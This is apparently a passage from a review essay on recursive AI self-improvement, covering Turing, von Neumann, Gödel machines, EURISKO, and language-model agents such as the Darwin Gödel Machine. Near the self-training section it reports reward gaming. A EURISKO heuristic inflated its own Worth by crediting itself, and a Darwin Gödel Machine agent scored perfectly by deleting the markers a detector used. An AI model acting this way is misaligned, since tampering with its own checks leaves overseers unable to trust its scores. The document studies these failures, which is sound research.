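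Hall set out three arguments against universality. The first is that no known intelligence shows runaway self-improvement. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimp-level AI, and humans learn in set phases, then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. The second argument comes from the history of AI research. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference included self-improvement among its seven topics, but in the following decades, programs that learned from experience could do so only within a field their makers had chosen, and more general programs "learned" only when people programmed them. The third argument is about inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that let a learner generalise from a few examples. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrower, so any learner quick enough to be useful must have a limited range.

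Hall also had six arguments on the other side. Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal method of prediction that finds any pattern in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Living cells offer an analogy. They reproduce themselves, though an engineer might have concluded that this was impossible because no factory can do it. Evolution also continued past single-celled life, where it ought to have stalled as the learning programs did, so Hall thought there must be some technique that keeps the search manageable as the structures become more complicated.

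Many people also feel that they could learn anything if they had the time, although Hall recognised that they might not notice what they can't think about. Chimpanzees have nearly the same genes as humans, but there were only about 100,000 of them, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Hall inferred from these comparisons that modern humans had crossed some mental threshold.

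Hall found the argument from science the most compelling. A single scientist forgets things, gets set in their ways, and dies. The scientific community outlives its members and has repeatedly replaced its most basic ideas, and he could see no upper limit to what it might learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He answered the argument about inductive bias in the same way, because a community can try many different assumptions even though individuals often start from the wrong ones.

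He concluded that universality is possible, and that the bootstrap fallacy is a generalisation from brains and programs that fall below it. But he set the threshold high. The average person might be just under it, and he wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would take off. Before there could be unlimited feedback, he thought, AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and there would have to be a community of them. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than other writers feared. (He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which now looks like a poor guess.)

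Hall defended self-improvement in principle but thought it required more general intelligence at the start than Yudkowsky did. His threshold, an IQ of 140, is little more than a guess. He supported it partly by noting that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers, and he admitted that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. His main example, science, is also weaker than he thought. Like the rest of culture, science is a case of weak self-improvement. It shows that a store of knowledge can grow for a long time, but not that an improver can improve itself without limit.

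### Is there a critical size?

Alan Turing (1950) described such a threshold in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below the critical size and keeps growing if it is above it. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. His average number of new ideas per idea plays the same role as the feedback factor *k*, with the same threshold at 1. But he didn't say what would put a mind above that threshold, and he admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument.

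In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked on the related puzzle of why machines generally make things simpler than themselves, when living things have had descendants more complicated than themselves. He concluded that there was a "critical size" of complexity. An automaton below that size can build only simpler ones, so the process degenerates, while one above it can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become explosive. He never defined complexity exactly, but he meant something like the ability to do difficult things.

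Von Neumann also designed an automaton that would be above the critical size. One part builds any machine from a description, a second copies descriptions, and a third controls the other two. The automaton carries a description of all three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate this description, has the builder follow it to make a new machine, and gives the copy to the new machine. A description that had to contain itself would be infinitely long. He avoided this by using one description twice, as instructions for the builder and as data for the copier.

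According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann said in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 that self-replication alone was trivial, since crystals do it without becoming more complex. He was looking for the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection could begin. *From Idea to Reality* likewise describes self-reproduction as his way of getting complex automata that could solve real problems, which required them to pass on their mutations.

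People who doubt that bootstrapping is easy can cite von Neumann in support of a threshold, but his threshold has little to do with intelligence, since even a bacterium is above it. If a builder needs only a machine with a description that it can copy, change and pass on, a very stupid core might be enough, given selection and a lot of time.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, proposed a version of the threshold for software. They replaced self-reproduction with "introspection", by which they mean a program's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself. They built the formal condition from three functions. The simulator *f*<sub>T</sub> takes the source code of a program and runs it for at most *T* steps. The evaluator *V* rates the run. The modifier *M* uses the rating to write a new version of the code.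 A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 then guarantees that there is a program ω for which

φ<sub>ω</sub> ≃ φ<sub>M(V(f<sub>T</sub>(ω)))</sub>

φ<sub>ω</sub> stands for whatever ω computes, and ≃ means that two programs give the same output for every input. The equation means that ω behaves like the revised program produced by simulating, rating and rewriting ω's code. The theorem applies only if all three functions always finish, so the simulation has a time limit.

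Zhang and colleagues conjectured that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of structure, and they proved part of the conjecture. If a finite program can make any edit it chooses to any part of itself, and can still do so afterwards, it must contain a complete description of its own working parts and machinery that rebuilds the program from that description. The proof assumes that nobody gives the program its own code from outside and that the program works out every edit itself.

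They also proved that a program with this structure can eventually turn itself into any other program. This takes little intelligence, because the program simply goes through every possible string in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything. It could reach the code of a general intelligence this way, but the number of strings to try grows exponentially with the length of that code, and the program would not recognize the code when it got there. Access to its own code lets a program change anything about itself, but does not give it a way to choose what to change.

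Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the structure does not guarantee better performance, and they proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement. They did not take their theorems to settle anything about language models. They reviewed experiments on those models separately and judged that the models had only fragmentary knowledge of how they work.

Their treatment of blind mutation is less satisfactory. They assumed that a program works out its own edits, which excludes random changes, and they assigned such changes to von Neumann's degenerative range, below the threshold. Yet earlier in the same paper they explained how random mutations in a self-reproducing machine could lead to Darwinian evolution and more sophisticated machines. Their result is about programs that edit themselves deliberately, so it leaves open whether a process that edits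 at random could reach general intelligence.

### Starting with a child

Turing had a more practical reason to begin with something small. He estimated that a machine might need about a billion binary digits of program and data to pass for a human in written conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years, if they discarded none of their work. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind instead and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", like a new notebook, and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. Hall calculated that this would take less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

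If Turing was right about the notebook, general intelligence needs far less design work than Yudkowsky thought. But the child machine doesn't improve itself into intelligence, because people supply what it lacks. A teacher provides the knowledge and needs some form of language to do so, because rewards and punishments alone convey very little. An experimenter provides the better designs. Turing didn't expect to find a good child machine on the first try, so he proposed to build one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

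People therefore do most of the improving in Turing's scheme, as Yudkowsky expected they would in the early years of a seed AI. The two disagreed mainly about how much must be built into the machine before teaching works. Turing thought opinions might vary on this, and considered both a very simple child machine and one with a complete system of logic built in. He reported that he had already taught a simple one a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" to count as a real success.

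### A program that proves its improvements

A machine can do without the experimenter if it can tell good changes from bad ones some other way. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed using mathematical proof. A Gödel machine starts with two programs, one that deals with the outside world, and may do so quite poorly, and one that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine does over its whole lifetime.

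The searcher tests short programs that write proofs, giving more running time to those it considers more probable. Along with a proof, such a program can propose a replacement for any or all of the machine's software. The machine is waiting for a proof of one particular kind of statement:

utility of switching to the replacement at time *t* > utility of carrying on as before

When a Gödel machine finds such a proof, and there is still time before *t*, it hands control to the replacement. The new code can overwrite everything except a few parts that belong to the hardware. It can even overwrite the proof searcher, so the machine can improve the process that finds its improvements.

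Schmidhuber proved that every such switch is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for a better replacement. The machine switches only after proving that switching is better than carrying on as before, and carrying on would include continuing the search and adopting any better replacement it found later. The theorem holds if the axioms are consistent, and "better" means better according to the utility function that the designers wrote down.

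This is the best theoretical case for starting with very little. The machine needs no broad competence at first, and if its axioms are true, any change it makes to itself is a good one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever make a change.

One obstacle is incompleteness. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change useful may therefore have to ignore some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber replied that humans couldn't do much with such rewrites either. That seems too hasty, since engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but could never prove to be improvements. Requiring proof protects the machine from bad changes, but it also makes the machine reject many good ones.

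Time is a more serious problem in practice. Schmidhuber's searcher is optimal in order of complexity, meaning it is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor. That factor is 1 divided by the probability the searcher initially assigns to that program. In a language with ten instructions, a program fifty instructions long has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the search could take 10⁵⁰ times as long as the program itself. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years for 10⁵⁰ steps.

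Schmidhuber answered that the machine might find a short proof of some simple improvement early on, such as doubling the speed of part of the searcher, and that a series of these could remove the slowdown. He noted that the machine doesn't have to calculate how useful a change is, but only has to prove that it is better than no change. But if even the easiest useful proof is long, the machine has to find it with the original, slow searcher, and Yudkowsky expected a weak program to be in this position. Broad axioms may make the problem worse, because assuming little about the environment makes it harder to prove that a change will help. Yampolskiy judged this kind of search theoretically optimal but not feasible in practice, and later builders of self-improving programs mostly used tests instead of proofs.

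### Evolution

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed a research programme modelled on evolution, which had needed no proofs, teacher or designer. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, thought that most of his colleagues were following what he called the manual path, discovering the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assuming that somebody would later put them together. He listed dozens of blocks and suspected that many more were unknown. The most ambitious systems of the time combined about six to thirteen. He thought that combining hundreds might take a very large team years or decades, on the scale of the Apollo programme.

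Clune therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that building a mind by hand would be extremely hard, but he drew the opposite conclusion and proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would start from scratch and learn to produce general AI. It would have to automatically design the structure of neural networks, invent the methods by which they learn, and create environments for them to learn in. He considered creating the environments the hardest. He argued partly from the history of computer vision, where researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then wrote only the feature detectors and let the program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let it learn everything. He thought the same would happen to the design of learning systems. He was very uncertain, but judged this path more likely to reach general AI first than building it by hand.

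He also argued that this is the only approach anyone can be sure will work, because it already has. Darwinian evolution is "remarkably unintelligent", yet it produced the human mind from the simplest replicators. Yudkowsky similarly described evolution as design and testing with an intelligence of zero. So an unintelligent core can lead to general intelligence.

However, one success doesn't show how likely success was. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligent life, so we would observe the same thing whether unintelligent life evolves intelligence on most planets or on one in a trillion.

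Evolution only slightly weakens the claim that general intelligence comes before strong self-improvement, because evolution was a case of weak self-improvement. An algorithm of Clune's kind could be weak in the same way, with a fixed outer program that produces better and better AIs. In both cases, general intelligence would come first, and whatever had it could then begin to redesign itself. Yudkowsky predicted this order.

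Evolution would be a counterexample if it also became much better at evolving long before there was any general intelligence. Hall's argument suggests this may have happened, since he thought some technique must have kept the search manageable as organisms became more complex, and evolution could have acquired that technique along the way. Organisms did become somewhat better at producing useful mutations, but nobody has measured how much the evolution of human intelligence depended on this. It is therefore safer to claim that general intelligence probably comes before recursive self-improvement than that it must.

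Yudkowsky conceded that general cognition might not be necessary for self-improvement, but he found that possibility disturbing. He could see how a system that doesn't deliberate might bootstrap itself in theory, but not how anyone could give such a system human moral concerns. This gave him a reason to build general intelligence first, even if a system without it could improve itself.

The claim about cost is easier to challenge, because both design work and computation contribute to cost. Evolution used no design work, but it used an amount of computation that Clune called "unfathomable". If computing power were free, a short program that imitated evolution might be the easiest way to build a mind. Whether a simple start is cheap therefore depends on how the price of computation compares with that of human ingenuity, and computation has been getting cheaper for decades. Clune was betting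 that researchers could find out what made evolution succeed and reproduce it with far less computation.

Researchers might well do better than evolution, since they can aim at intelligence and plan for it. But people have to design every such shortcut, which brings back some of the work that the simple start was supposed to avoid. Clune himself expected that researchers might have to supply some of the building blocks, such as the types of artificial neuron. And if the approach succeeds with a fixed outer algorithm, cheap computation rather than recursive self-improvement will have saved the builders work.

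## What happened when programs were set to improve themselves?

Since the late 1970s, researchers have been building programs that rewrite parts of themselves. Most of these programs improved for a while and then stopped, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but that doesn't confirm his explanation. A program might stop because it lacks general intelligence, but it might also stop because its builders represented its knowledge badly or because it has no reliable way to tell good changes from bad ones.

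### From AM to EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which could not change its own methods. Lenat finished AM at Stanford University in 1976. As Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, he gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to study the inverse of any interesting function. AM had no particular goal. It altered and combined its concepts and pursued the results that its heuristics rated highly. It went from sets to the natural numbers, then to addition and multiplication, and reached divisors and prime numbers by inverting multiplication.

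After about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it began defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that the heuristics he had written for sets were unsuitable for numbers. He wrote some new ones, and the share rose slightly. He then decided that a program should find its own heuristics.

The program EURISKO stored every concept as a record with labelled slots, including one for the concept's "Worth" on a scale up to 1,000 (Lenat, 1983). Its heuristics were records of the same kind, so one heuristic could examine, alter or create another.

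In one case, a heuristic, H12, had succeeded many times, and EURISKO had another heuristic for generalising anything with such a record. It therefore made a copy of H12 with OR in place of AND in the test for whether the rule might be relevant. The copy passed this test much more often but was never useful in any additional case. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed, recorded how the rules performed, and eventually kept two. One of these governed how EURISKO changed its own rules, by forbidding it to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic.

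EURISKO's most famous success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about fifty parameters with around ten possible values each, which allows 10⁵⁰ designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet. The program then simulated some 10,000 battles over about 1,300 hours of computing. After each battle it compared the two fleets and proposed rules that might explain the result. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game before.

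The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough for EURISKO in the first year. But many of its general rules about fleet design still applied, and it won again. EURISKO had become faster at designing fleets because it had gained expertise, but its method of learning had not improved.

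Lenat took 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and gave EURISKO 40%. He let the program run overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics he thought invalid and raised the ratings of those he understood and liked. He said neither could have won alone. EURISKO produced all the unusual designs, but Lenat removed errors that would otherwise have wasted enormous amounts of time. His daily judgement was part of the feedback loop, so the victory is weak evidence of what EURISKO would have done by itself.

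EURISKO did less well at improving itself. Lenat gave it descriptions of about 200 functions in Lisp, the language he had written it in. It found that one test of equality was a faster special case of another, and it substituted the faster test in parts of its own code. This occasionally helped, but most substitutions introduced bugs. Lenat had also stored the program's control procedure as ordinary concepts so that EURISKO could redesign it. Every attempt caused bugs, which he blamed partly on the program's poor grasp of programming. Yudkowsky later expected the same difficulty in any weak AI.

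EURISKO did better in a simulation of biological evolution. When the simulated animals mutated at random, they hardly improved. EURISKO then identified which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and used those patterns to guide later mutations. A single generation might then produce an animal with thicker fur, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Lenat reported that progress became quite rapid but gave no figures. A program without general intelligence had improved the process that generated its improvements, which counts slightly against a strict version of the claim that general intelligence must come first. But it did so inside one simple simulation, where Lenat had already defined what an animal was and how animals competed.

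### Why they stalled

Lenat changed his mind several times about why AM failed. At first he blamed the lack of new heuristics and assumed that a program could discover them just as it discovered mathematical concepts. This was much harder than he expected. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown concluded that the way a program represents its knowledge was crucial.

AM defined each concept by a small Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a mathematical idea often needs only a line or two of code, and a small change to that code often gives another meaningful idea. For example, AM could replace "set" with "list" in its two-line definition of a set of sets and get a definition of a list of lists. But as AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes mostly produced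 nonsense.

Heuristics had this problem from the start, because their conditions and actions could take up more than a page of code. Lenat divided them into many specialised slots. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, EURISKO began to find useful heuristics. It also invented about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and his colleagues still had to do the design work, spending about six years developing a language in which random changes were likely to make sense.

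In 1987 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum offered another explanation in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They argued that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well, and they now thought AM and EURISKO had stalled because the programs lacked the enormous store of common knowledge that people share. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's view, since it attributes the failure to a lack of broad competence rather than to a flaw in the feedback loop.

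In a mailing-list post that October, *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) complained that none of these explanations had been properly tested. He suggested that AM's basic operations might have led to a region full of interesting mathematics, in which case its heuristics hardly mattered. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already written a program that tried combinations of operations by brute force and found addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms. If Dietterich was right, AM's decline needs no special explanation, because its early discoveries were the easy ones near its starting point.

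Others found AM hard to assess. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, argued that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, noted that the results were difficult to reproduce or extend and that little work had built on them. EURISKO's record is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's account but weak evidence for it. A good test would run the same loop with cores of different ability and change nothing else.

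### Weaker and stronger cores

Language models made this comparison possible. A language model by itself only produces text. Programmers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control code that lets it act. The scaffold is ordinary software, so a model that can program can rewrite it.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer*, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) set a program to improve its own code. They wrote a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They rated the improver by the average score of the programs it returned, then gave it its own code to improve, with that average as the score to raise.

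The average rose over successive rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the core, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an openly available model. The loop and the starting code were the same, so the difference came from the model. The weaker models made the improver worse, whereas the toy model of feedback left out harmful changes.

This is good evidence that such a loop needs a reasonably capable core, perhaps partly because a capable model already knows useful methods. GPT-4's versions of the improver used beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which are standard search methods that it had presumably encountered in its training data. It did not have to discover them by trial and error, as EURISKO would have. But the experiment covered only a few small tasks, and Zelikman and colleagues said it was not full recursive self-improvement because GPT-4 itself never changed.

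*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) looked more closely at what a core needs. It compared two models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models practised through identical reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Afterwards, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

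Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results, backed up after failed attempts, set intermediate goals, and worked backwards from the target. Llama rarely did any of these. Gandhi and colleagues then briefly trained Llama on examples that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, it matched or exceeded Qwen. It did about as well when the examples showed the right habits but had wrong answers. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless text did not help.

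So Llama had lacked a few specific habits, not size or general ability. At least for one arithmetic game, a capable core seems to require less than "substantial general intelligence". However, the researchers supplied the habits through examples that a stronger model had written, so Llama did not develop them through its own practice. The learning algorithm also stayed the same, which makes this weak self-improvement.

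### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment in which agents rewrote their own scaffolds. Jeff Clune, one of its senior authors, had earlier proposed building AI by imitating evolution. The system follows Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in letting a program change its own code, but it relies on test results instead of proofs.

The system begins with an archive that contains one simple agent. The agent is built on a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and having many working offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.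 It is then given the proposal as a programming task and implements it in its own code, which produces a new agent.

The new agent first attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive and attempts more. In one experiment, the most promising agents attempted 200. An agent doesn't have to beat its parent to stay in the archive, which mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

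Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python software, often spread over several files. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. They also ran the best agents with other models and on the benchmark those agents had not trained on.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
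| The same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same agents with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains were real, since they partly carried over to tasks not used in the search. But scores from the search overstate the selected agent's ability. On Polyglot, the gain fell from 24 points on the 50 search tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark, probably because a search through 80 agents tends to pick one that was lucky on those tasks. The SWE-bench score of 50% may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

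How much a scaffold helped also depended heavily on the model inside it. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench added 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 10 with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The benefit of a newer model likewise depended on the scaffold. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor.

The agents found fairly ordinary improvements. They replaced whole-file editing with a tool that could change particular lines or phrases. They also learned to make several attempts at a task, ask a model to choose the best, and take earlier attempts into account. By the end, the best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but not as well as the best commercial systems. A single run took about two weeks and was expensive.

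Two further experiments removed parts of the system. One had no archive, and each agent built on the latest working version. A single bad change made all later progress harder. In the other, the original agent made every modification, so better agents entered the archive but never did the improving. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The full system outscored both reduced versions on both benchmarks.

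### Does the improver get better?

The experiment with a fixed improver matters most for recursive self-improvement, because rising scores alone don't show it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separate the thing being improved from whatever improves it. In slightly simplified notation, each round has the form

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ, *F*ₖ)

*X* is the system that changes, *I* is the improver, *F* is the feedback it receives, and *k* counts rounds. In weak self-improvement, *X* can get better every round while *I* stays the same.

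In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent is both *X* and most of *I*, because it modifies itself. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at changing its own code. Holding the improver at *I*₀ tests this assumption. The full system went further than the version with the fixed improver, so its later agents were probably better improvers. This is the experiment's best evidence of recursion. It is also plausible that later agents were better improvers, because an agent that can edit single lines should find it easier to add the next feature.

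This is still a long way from a feedback factor above 1. The experiment showed that progress continued for longer when the improver could change, but not that each round made the next one larger or reduced the resources it needed. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would bring further gains. The procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive was fixed, as was the language model that generated most of the reasoning.

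Sunehag (2026) proposed a stricter criterion in *From Grind to Grasp*. A system shows positive "recursive gain" when it helps build a successor that is better than itself at making improvements. The successor must either need less work to make an improvement of similar size or make a larger one with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems.

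This criterion takes into account how much computation an agent uses. Some of the best agent's score came from attempting a task several times and choosing the best result, which requires more computation. Sunehag calls this kind of success "grind", in contrast to "grasp", the ability to achieve the same result with less work. An agent that solves more problems by making more attempts may be no more efficient at producing a better successor. Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself also depends on whether the system includes the scaffold, which improved considerably, or only the language model, which did not improve.

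Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe two things that a demonstration of recursive self-improvement has to show. First, what a system retains from earlier improvements must make its next revision better. Second, the improver must then use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. They propose a controlled test over two rounds. One way to test the first requirement would be to give an early and a late improver the same unfamiliar program, budget and feedback, and compare what they produce. To test the second, each could then revise its own method before the comparison is repeated. They also reviewed studies of robots and found several that improved the learning procedure, but none that isolated a gain from recursion.

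Newer systems address some of these weaknesses. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues built after finding that an agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. Their system therefore rates an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It outperformed earlier self-improving agents on both SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less computing time. The finding led to a better search, but it also casts doubt on the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. If that assumption fails even when the improvement is itself a coding task, benchmark scores can't replace a direct measurement of an agent's ability to improve.

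Other systems let the program change more of the loop. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure that decides how they modify themselves, and they have improved in more than one field. Lenat wanted the same from EURISKO when he opened its control procedure to editing. Language models are much better programmers than EURISKO was, so they can make such edits without always breaking the program. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience. The agents in such work usually still edit the scaffold, not the model inside it.

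### Self-training and the evaluator

A model can also change itself more deeply by training on its own output. This works only if an evaluator can distinguish good output from bad. The evaluator might be a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model.

Suppose a model solves 30 out of 100 problems of some kind. It writes 100 solutions, trains on those that an evaluator accepts, and then gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as in its training data. (Real training is messier.) If the evaluator accepts everything, the model trains on 30% correct answers and does not improve. If the evaluator accepts only correct answers, the model can improve greatly.

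Now suppose that the evaluator catches every mistake except one kind, which accounts for seven of the 70 wrong answers. It accepts 37 solutions, of which 30 are right, so the model improves to 81%. In the next round, all the remaining mistakes are of the kind that the evaluator misses, so it accepts every solution, and the model stays at 81% however many more rounds it runs.

Without outside information, the model may get worse. If it grades its own answers, it tends to approve the mistakes it makes confidently, and training makes them more common. Its answers can also become less varied. A correct method that appears in one in 200 solutions will be missing from a random sample of 100 about 60% of the time, and a model that trains only on that sample may lose the method. Over many generations, such losses narrow the model's range of answers, which researchers call model collapse.

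Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers. They ranked evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work, and judged that self-improvement across the field is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators. That judgment is an informed reading of the literature, not a measured correlation. Self-training works for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and degrades where it can't. One person classified the papers, almost three-quarters of which appeared in 2026.

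Huang and colleagues found that language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, repeated revision improved fluency, style and terminology much more than accuracy, because it moved the text towards the reviser's own habits instead of correcting errors. Models revise better when they can compare their work with explicit requirements. Most newer systems therefore use a program, a search or some other external check, which Chen and colleagues describe as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

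EURISKO had run into the same limits decades earlier. It did well at Traveller because the tournament rules supplied an almost perfect evaluator, which it could run thousands of times. It also exploited flaws in those rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough. This helped it win the tournament but was useless for designing a real navy. Lenat saw a more general limit, that a program learning from a simulator based on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but would never find Einstein's.

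A self-improving program can also tamper with its own evaluation. One of EURISKO's new heuristics quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to change. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in which models falsely reported having used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

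Both cases show why a system that can rewrite everything, including its own standard of success, may be worse at improving itself than one with a fixed standard. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all current work keeps the evaluator outside the self-improvement loop. They call this bounded self-refinement, and reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change their own criteria. A fixed evaluator prevents a system from raising its score by changing the standard, but limits what the system can learn to do.

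The limit is even tighter for robots. Luo and colleagues point out that a coding agent can test thousands of changes in parallel and undo the bad ones, whereas a robot has to repeat each movement in real time, wears out its parts, and may break things. Its sensors can also register a light touch as a secure grip. If the robot trains on that false success, it will repeat the error with real objects.

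### Intelligence or evaluation?

These results support part of Yudkowsky's explanation. If weak programs stall because they lack intelligence, a stronger model should get further in the same loop with the same tests, and GPT-4 did. The explanation also fits EURISKO, whose attempts to rewrite its control code failed because it understood too little about programming. The language-model systems are not counterexamples to the claim about order, because each began improving its scaffold only after somebody else had built a core that could read, write and program across many fields.

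A better evaluator makes a great deal of difference to how much a given model improves, so intelligence is not the only bottleneck. The same model can improve by practicing programming, where answers can be checked, and get worse by practicing tasks where nobody can check them. Yudkowsky touched on this when he expected programmers to give a young AI simple measures of success for small parts of itself, but he treated evaluation mainly as a problem of the early stages, before the AI understood enough to judge its own design.

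Greater intelligence helps with evaluation, because a more capable system can write better tests, notice misleading scores, and design experiments. It still has to run those experiments, since it can't find out by thought alone how a robot's grip will behave or whether a new training method works at full scale. Evaluation could therefore remain a bottleneck even after a system has general intelligence, which bears more on Yudkowsky's claim about consequence than on his claim about order. An AI as capable as its builders could no doubt speed up its memory search and confirm the improvement by timing it. To make itself more intelligent in general, it would need a reliable test of general intelligence that is practical to run many times, which its builders also lack.

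## Does the starting system have to be designed, or can it be learned?

The language models in those experiments could read, reason and write programs before anyone set them to improve anything, and nobody had designed these abilities part by part. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought somebody would have to design them that way, and this premise has held up worse than any other behind his claim.

### Physics envy

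Yudkowsky objected to "physics envy", the hope of finding one process behind intelligence, because he thought AI and physics were different kinds of problems. A physicist can win a Nobel Prize by finding an unknown layer under the known ones. In AI, everyone already knows that the bottom layer is ones and zeros, and the work is to build something out of them. Someone who knows that a bicycle is made of atoms still doesn't know which atoms to use or where to put them. He quoted the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the study of living things to reverse engineering because evolution doesn't select for simple and general designs.

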